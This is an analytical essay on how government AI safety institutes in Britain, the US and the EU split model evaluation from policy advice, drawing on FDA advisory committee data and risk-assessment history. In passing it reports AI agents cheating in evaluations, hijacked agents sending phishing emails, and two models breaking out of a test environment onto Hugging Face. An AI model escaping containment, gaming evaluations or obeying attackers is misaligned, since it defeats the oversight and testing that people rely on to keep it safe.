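# Designing the role of technical experts in government AI safety evaluation

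## Government AI evaluators and the two jobs they are given

An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff test advanced AI systems. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The British one, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, the policy writers Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten other countries with similar bodies, including France and Japan.

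Governments give the staff of these bodies two jobs. One is evaluation, which means testing what an AI system can do or how it behaves and reporting the method along with the result. The other is policy advice, which means telling a decision-maker what a finding means for a decision, either by setting out options or by recommending one. A government that wants its staff to do both jobs has to put them in a mandate, a written statement of what a body or its staff must, may and may not do. The British and American mandates cover evaluation at length, but the British one is vague about advice and the American one does not list it as a duty.

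The think tank IAPS found in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that the British, American and Japanese institutes had three features in common. They were technical bodies inside government, they had a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI rather than AI in general, and they had no regulatory powers. The lack of regulatory powers matters most for the experts' role. When reviewers at a drug regulator assess a medicine, their own agency decides whether it can be sold. AISI's testers depend on a company or a minister to act on their results, so they have to influence policy mostly through advice.

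### From access to report

Evaluators need access to a model before they can test it. For a commercial system that is not yet on sale, they need the developer's agreement, because neither AISI nor CAISSI can order a company to hand a model over. Testing on these terms is usually called voluntary access. Open-weight models need no agreement, since anyone can download them. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on June 16, 2026, and CAISSI's assessment of it appears on the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

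The testers then need a question narrow enough to answer. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas to evaluate. The first is dual-use capabilities, meaning how much a model helps someone commit cybercrime, run a disinformation campaign or acquire a weapon. The others are harms to society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control, which covers a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt to attempts to stop it.

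To measure how much a new model helps with cyber attacks, for example, testers set it tasks with a checkable outcome, such as breaking into a practice network. They give the model the tools a real attacker would have, run it many times, and record how often it succeeds and how far it gets when it fails. A score means little alone, so they compare it with those of earlier models or human experts.

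Building good tasks is slow work, and outside firms do some of it. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) from its partnership with CAISSI. DualChem is meant to help agencies judge the risk that AI models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). AISI wrote Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use.

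Testing safeguards requires a different method. Evaluators act as attackers, using automated or hand-written attacks on the whole system or examining its protective components one at a time.

Scores can mislead in both directions. A poor prompt or a missing tool can make a capable model look harmless, an error that the UK government's 2023 paper calls the evaluation-capability gap. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and CAISSI's research blog has a post on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. Even in a careful evaluation, a model that completes an attack has shown that it can carry out that attack, while a model that fails has shown only that it failed with the evaluators' prompts and tools in the time they had. Ministers accepted this from the start, writing that AISI would not designate any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions.

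Government evaluators report their findings differently to different readers. They tell developers about weaknesses in time to fix them. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the work as testing systems with their developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used." Companies later publish some of these findings. OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, according to the news outlet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The public mostly sees combined results. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* pooled results for more than 30 models over two years, according to techUK's summary, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends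 Report* (2025).

### What advising consists of

Advice has no such sequence of steps. Much of it is routine briefing, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) lists "informing policymakers across the UK and allied governments" among its main activities, next to testing. Some advice is given in a hurry. The best recent example is de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), a four-page letter from AISI's two directors dated Sunday, November 29.

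On the Monday, Burnham quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. According to the Straits Times article *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months." They believed, though they were "highly uncertain," that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

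None of these statements is a test result. A test can show what one model did on a given set of tasks, but the second statement is a forecast about a whole industry. It presumably draws on years of evaluations, but it also relies on a good deal of judgment about what companies will do next, and the directors themselves flagged the uncertainty. The statements are mild policy advice, since in the passages Burnham read out, the directors described a danger and left the remedy to him.

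He supplied one the same day. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called for international agreement on four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and the public can be confident AI is a force for good. He also gave AISI, which tests the models, a role in writing the standards. Before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, it is to publish details of new international standards for governments to discuss. He also offered its expertise to AI companies and other countries.

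In the United States, the advisory job has looked more like a series of meetings. Transformer reported that Chris Fall, the center's head at the time, held technical meetings with Anthropic and with administration officials in 2026, when the administration was deciding what to do about the company's Mythos. Other people made the decision.

### AISI: a policy paper and a large budget

The closest thing AISI has to a charter is still the 2023 policy paper that ministers presented to Parliament. AISI's stated mission is to keep sudden advances in AI from catching Britain and humanity off guard. Its three functions are to conduct evaluations, do foundational research on AI safety, and exchange information with policymakers, companies, allies, academics and the public. AISI "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation."

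The third function covers advice, in the form of sharing findings with policymakers and giving departments "the technical support needed to understand and respond to AI systems." The three functions don't specify whether AISI's staff may recommend a course of action. The omission is odd because ministers addressed the same question for a different group elsewhere in the paper. They wrote that an international report on the state of AI science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and with its secretariat at AISI, would make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

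In July 2026, Burnham split up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved AISI from there to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in public services (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). AISI's website still named the old department at the end of November. The same reorganization created an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet to run overall strategy and "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth. AISI's testers now work closer to the people they advise, but they also share a department with the officials responsible for spreading AI through the civil service, who will not always welcome poor test results.

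AISI is well funded by the standards of the field. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, over £15 million in research grants to give out, and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not give a period. That would add £40 million a year over three years, or £24 million a year over five.

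Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill, and that only legislation could change this.

### CAISSI: six duties and a small office

CAISSI is part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards, which belongs to the Commerce Department. NIST describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing commercial AI systems, and lists six duties:

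- to develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards;
- to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of international competition;
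- to look for security holes and hidden malicious behavior in adversaries' systems;
- to coordinate with other agencies, including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence community, on evaluation methods and on evaluations themselves;
- to represent US interests abroad, and in particular to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments."

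Four of the six duties concern evaluation, and one concerns guidelines and standards. None is to advise American officials on what to do about a result, although officials plainly want that from the center, as the Mythos meetings showed. The sixth duty goes well beyond advice by committing the center to one side of a policy argument, the view that foreign regulation of American AI is a burden to resist. Yet the center also publishes, or has published, assessments of American and foreign models that foreign governments might use in deciding what to regulate. A foreign official reading a mild CAISSI assessment of an American model therefore has fair reason to question it, however good the testing.

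Press accounts give different figures for the center's budget because they count different money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 and says AISI has almost six times as much. The $10 million is what Congress appropriates. The higher figure includes half of a $10 million loan, split over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The two ratios are also consistent, since the British budget of £66 million is between $80 million and $90 million, which is about eight times $10 million and a little under six times $15 million.

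Two proposals would authorize larger amounts. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the center into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would authorize $20 million, the most that House procedure allowed. A broader draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million. In either case, Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

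Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which would put CAISI's staff in the dozens. CAISI is reputed to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but it has no power over anyone. When Obernolte's bill came up, none of CAISI's duties were in statute, and neither the federal government nor the AI companies were legally obliged to heed its findings. Its place in NIST is also now partly a formality, since its officials were asked in autumn 2026 to report informally to a White House office as well, according to the Associated Press.

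### The EU AI Office: evaluation with penalties

The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, tests models to enforce a law, the AI Act. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the Act, companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind that can write, code and answer questions on any subject, have had legal duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

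The Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) lists the AI Office's new powers by article in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Article 91 lets the Office demand technical documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and require access to do so. Article 93 covers corrective measures, up to taking the model off the market, and Article 101 covers fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The articles follow the likely order of a case, since the Act has the Office evaluate a model mainly when documents fail to settle whether a company complies, or when it needs to investigate a serious risk.

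The duties behind these powers include documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also act against risks of cyber attack, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and damage to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A test result in Brussels can therefore become evidence against a company, and a company facing a fine on that scale will have its lawyers examine the test method closely. AISI's testers face less of this pressure, since the worst a developer can do is disagree or stop cooperating.

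The EU's AI Office has legal powers but a small staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people a few days before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, about a third the size of AISI's technical staff. Legal powers also don't guarantee that the Office learns of incidents early. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post and urged the Office to use its powers more actively. The Office now has other ways to learn of problems: a complaints tool for the public, another for businesses that build on someone else's model, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies.

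The AI Act also provides for advice from outside the civil service, through a Scientific Panel of experts whom the Commission selects and who must be independent of every AI provider. They can send the AI Office a formal alert that a model poses a risk at EU level, advise on which models belong in the most dangerous class, and help to develop evaluation methods. The Commission may also appoint panel members to carry out evaluations on its behalf, so the panel, like AISI, can do both jobs. The panel adds a legal statement of whom its members must be independent of and what they may formally say. It has little track record so far. It held its second regular meeting, the first in person, on November 23, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

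### Why the same people get both jobs

Few people can do this work, and governments compete for them with companies that pay much more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset. A government that wanted separate teams to evaluate and advise would have to hire both from the same small pool. The advisers would still need to understand the tests well enough to explain, for instance, why a model's failure at a task is weak evidence of safety, and the people who understand that best are usually the ones who ran the test. The pool is even smaller for evaluations that touch on national security, because they draw on knowledge that only a few officials may see. Until the end of September 2026, one person was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI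 Security Institute* (2026).

Decisions also come fast. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a Saturday, AISI's letter was dated Sunday, and by Monday afternoon he was quoting it in Parliament. In the American case, the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the model went offline. On that schedule, nobody has time to write up an evaluation, pass it to a separate advisory unit and wait for that unit to interpret it, so officials call the person who ran the test.

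The two jobs compete for testers' time. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee inquiring into AI, business and the workforce complained in a letter published by the UK Parliament that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a meeting and then offered a date when members would be away. Overwork may or may not have been the reason, but every such request goes to an organization with models waiting for tests before release, and Britain has just promised AISI's help to companies and foreign governments.

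Anyone who writes a mandate for a body like this has to decide who evaluates, who advises, and who, if anyone, does both. Setting the rules for these roles is harder. The rules must cover whether an evaluator may recommend a decision or only lay out the options, who may give instructions about a finding, and how much of a tester's week a minister can claim. American agencies that approve drugs, set air-quality limits, recommend vaccines and investigate transport accidents have dealt with versions of these questions for decades, with successes and some bad failures. Their record is the best available guide to which rules work.

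## Sorting the tasks from test result to recommendation

A mandate that gives "the science" to evaluators and "the policy" to advisers leaves the staff to argue over every sentence that is a bit of both, and many of the important ones are. The work is easier to assign in smaller pieces. Five will do for nearly any report on an AI model:

- a score, which records how one model did on a set of tasks under stated conditions;
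- a comparison of that score with the scores of other models or of people;
- an estimate of harm, meaning who could do what damage with the model and how likely that is;
- options, meaning what a government or a company could do about the harm and what each course would cost;
- a recommendation to take one of those courses.

Scores and comparisons are clearly evaluation, while options and recommendations are policy advice. The estimate of harm is harder to classify because evaluators have some of the evidence for it but rarely know how many criminals would use the model or how quickly the likely victims would fix their software.

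In an early project, the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to test whether a language model makes it easier for a novice to carry out a cyberattack. The firm's experts broke an attack into separate tasks and scored the model on each against expert performance. Nobody measured how far a novice would get without the model, so the institute could conclude only that there "may be" a limited number of tasks on which a model helps. A firmer answer needs a human uplift evaluation, the institute's term for comparing what people can do with the model with what they can do using existing tools such as web search.

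### Value judgments inside the measurements

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that values enter well before anyone starts listing options. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who checks that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand far more confidence than someone who checks a batch of belt buckles for defects.

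Evaluators can make fewer value judgments themselves if they report a probability and let others decide whether it is high enough. Rudner replied that this takes the same kind of decision, because reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is the right one. But an evaluator who reports a 39% success rate with its margin of error seems to commit to much less than one who calls the model dangerous, and readers with different worries can all use the number. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion, arguing that science advisers have to make value judgments for practical reasons when they report to policymakers. Evaluators bring back some of that judgment when they describe results with words such as "probably" and "significant".

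*Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, a 2000 paper by the philosopher Heather Douglas, traces these judgments through laboratory studies of dioxins, a group of pollutants suspected of causing cancer. Douglas used Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. A stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms, which lead to needless costs for industry, but misses more real effects, which harms public health. A larger study would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million.

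Her best example is a 1978 rat study by Dow Chemical toxicologists that became central to dioxin regulation. Pathologists recounted the tumors on the same liver slides in 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and in 1990, at the request of the paper industry, and got a different total each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on the borderline slides, so they voted and called it a consensus when four agreed. Maine relaxed its regulation after that recount, although nobody had repeated the experiment.

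Douglas argues that values may help decide how much evidence a borderline slide needs before it counts as a tumor, but that a pathologist who finds a tumor because he wants one has done bad science. Other philosophers, including Ernan McMullin, would leave it to the people who apply the science to weigh the consequences of error. Douglas answers that those people never see most of the small choices scientists make, so they cannot weigh them.

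Staff who test AI models face the same kinds of choices, which differ at each step. To produce a score, they decide which abilities to test, how many attempts to allow and what counts as success. An evaluator who stops after twenty attempts may miss a dangerous ability, while one who keeps raising the budget until something works may warn about an attack that no real criminal would pay for. In a comparison, the most important choice is what to compare the model with. To estimate harm, the writer decides whose losses count, whether to plan for the likely case or the worst one, and where to set the threshold for a warning. Leaving an option off the list given to a minister can steer the decision, even though the list looks neutral. Value judgments are easiest to see in a recommendation, which weighs safety against cost, growth and diplomacy.

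### The Red Book: a distinction without a wall

American regulators had this argument in the early 1980s, when their decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and other substances were under attack. Congress provided for a study, which led to *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually known as the Red Book. The National Research Council, the operating arm of the US National Academies, produced it.

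The National Academies committee wanted agencies to keep a clear conceptual distinction between risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how bad a harm is, and risk management, which decides what to do about it. The committee accepted that assessors make policy judgments when they choose assumptions where the data run out, but it wanted agencies to keep the politics and economics of a particular regulation from influencing those choices. It warned that if outsiders even suspect such influence, the assessment loses credibility and the decision based on it may lose legitimacy.

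One way to guard the distinction would have been to put assessors in an organization of their own, as a bill of the time, H.R. 638, proposed. The committee advised against moving them out of the regulatory agencies, and it gave several reasons:

- Its survey of agencies found no clear evidence that political influence on assessments depended on how far apart the two staffs sat.
- Assessors need to know which options are under consideration, because they have to calculate what exposure each would leave, and new options appear as the work goes on.
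- Decision-makers need to hear directly from assessors how good the evidence is and how much the answer depends on the assumptions.
- Separate assessors may deliver late, or in a form nobody can use.
- Reorganization causes disruption and does nothing about the basic problem, which was missing data.

The survey is the weakest of these. The committee compared a modest number of agencies without a controlled test, and its chairman called its judgments "necessarily subjective". The points about communication are more reliable, since they follow from how the work is done.

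The committee proposed written assessments and outside review instead of institutional separation. Before deciding whether to regulate, an agency should publish a detailed assessment that separates the scientific basis of its conclusions from the policy basis. An independent panel should then review the assessment before the agency announces a course of action, because agencies are less receptive to criticism afterwards. The panel's criticism would not bind the agency. Uniform guidelines would settle in advance which assumptions to use when data are missing, so that nobody could pick them to suit a particular case.

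EPA says it has followed the Red Book's principles ever since. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) kept those principles but put them inside a broader framework for making decisions. The National Academies committee found that guidance based on the council's earlier reports had mainly aimed to improve the assessments, with little attention to the decisions they were for. To make assessments more useful, the new framework brought the risks and the options for managing them into one process. For a body that tests AI models, this means asking which decisions are open before designing the test. Evaluators can do that without choosing among the options themselves.

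### The science charade

The Red Book's distinction depends on assessors admitting where the science stops. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (1995) argued that American agencies seldom did this. Instead, they exaggerated how much science contributed to a standard, which let them avoid answering for the policy choices in it.

She starts from the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg's term "trans-science", which means questions that can be asked of science but that science cannot answer. Suppose an agency wants to know how much formaldehyde in drinking water would give people a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. It must first decide whether to count all the tumors in its test animals or only the malignant ones, which is a policy choice, though counting them is science. It must then pick a curve to predict the effect of low doses from the effect of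 high ones, and assume how much more sensitive people are than mice, often a hundred times. Both are policy choices. Scientists can estimate how much water adults drink and provide some plausible models of how the body absorbs the chemical, but choosing among the models is a policy choice.

The choice of dose-response curve can outweigh every other factor in a risk estimate. For the same exposure to saccharin, different curves gave estimates ranging from one death per billion people to 1,200 cancers per million. An experiment to show directly that a low dose causes fewer than one cancer in a million animals would need about six million rodents.

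At the end of such a chain, the agency publishes a single number that looks like a measurement. Wagner thought that officials often produce the charade unwittingly, by handing the whole question to staff scientists, who either keep looking for an answer that science cannot give or fill the gaps with their own values. She thought other cases were deliberate, because officials find it easier to face courts, interest groups and politicians with a scientific finding than with a choice. The public then cannot argue about the choice, and the standards come slowly. By 1987 agencies had issued fewer than 15% of the standards they needed under science-based laws. Wagner's reading of the rulemaking documents is good evidence of how agencies describe their choices but weaker evidence of their motives, and, as she allows, the delays surely had other causes too.

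AI testing also raises trans-scientific questions. Nobody can release the same model both with and without a safeguard and compare the number of attacks. Whether a model is safe enough to release also depends on how much risk to accept, so laboratory tests alone cannot answer it.

### GLM-5.2, sentence by sentence

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report dated July 8, is a good example because it is careful. CAISI's (2026) website summary has nine findings, and each can be placed in the sequence of tasks from test result to recommendation.

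| What CAISI found, in short | Step | Judgment inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release | Comparison | Which tests make up "capable", and how sure "probably" is |
| Overall about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025 | Comparison | The same mix of tests |
| At hacking, about level with Opus 4.6, from February 2026 | Comparison | Which hacking tasks matter |
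| Mixed results on safeguards and security | Comparison, leaning toward harm | What a good result would be |
| Safeguards allow help with developing exploits | Score | Whether such help is misuse, since defenders write exploits too |
| Blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than US models | Comparison | Which questions are sensitive |
| Seems harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models | Comparison | Which attacks to try, and for how long |
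| The tests cover only jailbreaks by prompt | Score (a limit on it) | Little |
| Anyone who runs the model themselves can get around its safeguards | Estimate of harm | Which threat to worry about |

The report contains no options or recommendation. Five of its nine findings are comparisons, and a sixth is mostly one, so the choices behind the comparisons matter a lot. CAISI fits a statistical model borrowed from school testing, called item response theory. It gives each AI model one ability level θ and each task one difficulty δ, and the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function. On the published scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model that solves a task half the time would solve it about 91% of the time with 400 more points. The overall ranking pools 15 benchmarks and 35 models, so changing the mix of benchmarks changes what "overall"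 means. CAISI tested abstract reasoning in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 earlier in the year, but the GLM-5.2 results table has an extra hacking benchmark instead.

Two software tests show how much the mix matters. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private so that no developer can train on it, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed its model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI, relying on its private benchmark, put it well below the older Opus 4.6. An evaluator who had only the public test would have rated the model much more favorably.

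CAISI also tried to avoid underrating the models. It ran the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what they could do, and it gave GLM-5.2 the developer's own prompt for mathematics, without which scores fell by 5 to 10%. These choices suit a comparison of which country's developers are ahead. They work less well for judging what a criminal could do tomorrow, because the criminal gets the American models with the safeguards on but can remove GLM-5.2's.

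The safeguard tests raise the question of what to count as misuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that CAISI had written to be openly malicious, but none of the ten tasks that asked for a working exploit without giving a reason. On biology, CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so a higher rate of answering does not by itself show how much harm the model could cause.

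CAISI's only finding that clearly belongs under harm is that users can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model. This is true and well known, and it probably matters more to a minister than anything in the results table. But CAISI tested no version with the built-in safeguards removed, and readers should be able to tell that the finding rests on general knowledge instead of these tests. CAISI also doesn't address who would use the model for attacks or how much damage they might do.

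The report also does not help officials develop options. CAISI tested the model only on its own servers, not on Z.ai's service or those of other companies that host it, and warns that results on those services may differ, especially on safeguards. An official deciding whether to press the hosting companies for better filters would need another evaluation. The Red Book committee foresaw this problem for assessors who do not know which options are being considered.

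A few facts in the report fit none of the five steps, such as Z.ai's stock market listing and its rise in value from $7 billion to $65 billion. They serve CAISI's separate duty to track international competition. A mandate can require such facts, but they belong under a separate heading so that readers don't mistake them for evidence about risk.

### DeepSeek, 2025: adoption and national security

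The center's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, ten months earlier, was broader. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's September 30, 2025 announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

Some of the comparisons show large, clear differences. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow an attacker's instructions, and in a simulation the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. The cost finding is weaker. NIST claims in a heading that DeepSeek costs more than "comparable U.S.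 models", but its evidence is that one American model cost 35% less.

Adoption could belong to either of two steps. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. In an estimate of harm, that figure would indicate how many people a flaw could reach, the same role water consumption has in the formaldehyde case. NIST also listed adoption among the things on which DeepSeek trails, where it is a measure of commercial competitiveness. Because the figure can be used either way, the writer has to choose one.

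NIST also warned that DeepSeek's security flaws and censorship may pose a risk to app developers, consumers and US national security. This is a minimal estimate of harm. The simulated attacks show how app developers would be harmed, but NIST's announcement does not explain how national security would be, or estimate the likelihood of harm to any of the three.

One of the scores measured censorship. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This score depended on a political judgment, because someone had to choose the narratives and decide which were false. The judgment was defensible, and CAISI published its method, but the choice of narratives still affects the scores. When CAISI (2025) tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, that December, it used an expanded set of questions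 and narratives and warned readers not to compare the new scores with the old.

The recommendation came from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who said in the same announcement that DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." A minister is entitled to that opinion, but by saying "shows" Lutnick attributed it to the test. The center had tested three models from one Chinese company, which is no evidence about French or Canadian models. This is milder than what Wagner described, since Lutnick spoke under his own name, but the announcement still presented a policy alongside the evidence as if it followed from it.

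CAISI's GLM-5.2 report leaves out adoption, political censorship and national security. The center's listed duties still include adoption and foreign influence, so presumably someone chose to narrow the report. The narrower scope makes its findings easier to defend but less useful to an official worried about Chinese models.

### A test for any sentence

To place a sentence, ask what would make its writer take it back:

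- If running the same test again could do it, the sentence is a score.
- If testing a different model could do it, it is a comparison.
- If news about attackers, victims or defenses could do it, it is an estimate of harm.
- If a new law, budget or technical fix could do it, it describes an option.
- If the writer would give it up only after changing their mind about what the government should want, it is a recommendation.

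A sentence that makes two kinds of claim should be split in two, since different people may have to sign them. Lutnick's sentence would become a comparison that CAISI could sign and a recommendation that only he could sign.

For scores, comparisons and estimates of harm, experts should also ask whether a colleague who feared the opposite mistake would have described the same data differently. If so, the report should state the threshold next to the claim. For example, "GLM-5.2's safeguards allow assistance with agentic cyber exploit development" would become "GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-development tasks, and we count that as a gap in its safeguards, although defenders do the same work."

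## How far expert advice changes government decisions

Testers who make recommendations as well as report results risk some of their reputation for neutrality, usually because they expect to change the decision. Most of the evidence on whether advice changes decisions comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs and medical devices can go on sale. Before a hard decision, the FDA can call an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that a US agency consults formally and usually in public. The panel hears from the company and FDA staff, discusses the evidence and, in most cases, votes on a question such as whether the agency should approve the drug. The vote does not bind the FDA, so researchers measure the follow rate, the share of cases in which the agency's decision matched the vote.

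*Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) traces the FDA's use of advisory committees to the 1960s, when a new law required the agency to judge whether drugs worked and it lacked the expertise to do so. The FDA later hired its own experts but kept the committees. Panelists today run no tests of their own and advise an agency that has already reviewed the data, so they are closer to an AI safety institute's advisers than to its evaluators.

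### Two counts of FDA votes

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compares committee votes on drugs and medical devices at 376 meetings from 2008 through 2015 with what the FDA did within a year. The agency followed the committee's advice 78% of the time. When it disagreed, it was stricter than its advisers in three-quarters of cases.

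*When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan 2019) gives the counts behind those percentages. The FDA was stricter than the committee in 62 cases, 48 of them new products that the committee had favored, and more lenient in 21. The rate of disagreement was highest for safety questions about products already on sale, such as whether to add a warning to the label. The FDA departed from the committee in 13 of 27 such meetings, and in 12 of the 13 the committee had wanted an action that the agency did not take. These counts imply that in 73 of the 83 disagreements the advisers favored a change that the FDA had not made a year later. This pattern looks more like slowness than strictness, and the FDA later approved 29 of the 48 new products.

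*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 through 2021. By November 2022, the agency had followed 262 of the 298 votes that could be compared with a decision, or 88%. For new drugs, it had followed 97% of the votes in favor and 67% of the votes against. Of the 25 disagreements over new drugs, 20 were approvals after a vote against, the opposite of the pattern in the earlier study.

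The two studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA or its advisers are more cautious. Much of the difference comes from how long the researchers waited before checking the FDA's decisions. When Daval and colleagues also checked the new-drug votes in their study after one year, the direction of disagreement reversed.

| New drugs, 2010–2021 | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
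| Vote in favor, FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Vote against, FDA did not approve | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Vote in favor, no approval | 22 | 5 |
| Vote against, FDA approved | 8 | 20 |

(The second column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.)

At one year, the FDA was the stricter party in 22 of 30 disagreements (73%), close to the 75% that Zhang and colleagues found. It later approved most of the drugs it had held back, along with some that its advisers had turned down. The median time to approval was 74 days after a vote in favor and 700 days after a vote against. If a company returns years later with a better trial and wins approval, the FDA has not overruled its advisers, but a count with a long follow-up still includes the approval as an overruling. Anyone who quotes a follow rate should therefore say when the counting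 stopped.

Other counts fall in the same range. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the FDA had followed 75 of 88 advisory committee votes on drugs (85%) within 12 months. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) cites a federal database of advisory committees in which the FDA fully follows 84% of recommendations and partly follows another 10%.

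### Why a high follow rate is weak evidence of influence

Committee votes and FDA decisions would sometimes agree by chance. In the November 2022 figures, committees voted for 147 of 207 new drugs and the FDA approved 162. Because both favored most of the drugs, votes and decisions would match about 62% of the time even if they were unrelated. They actually matched 88% of the time. The votes are clearly related to the decisions, but the match is only 26 points above chance, and influence may not explain all of that difference.

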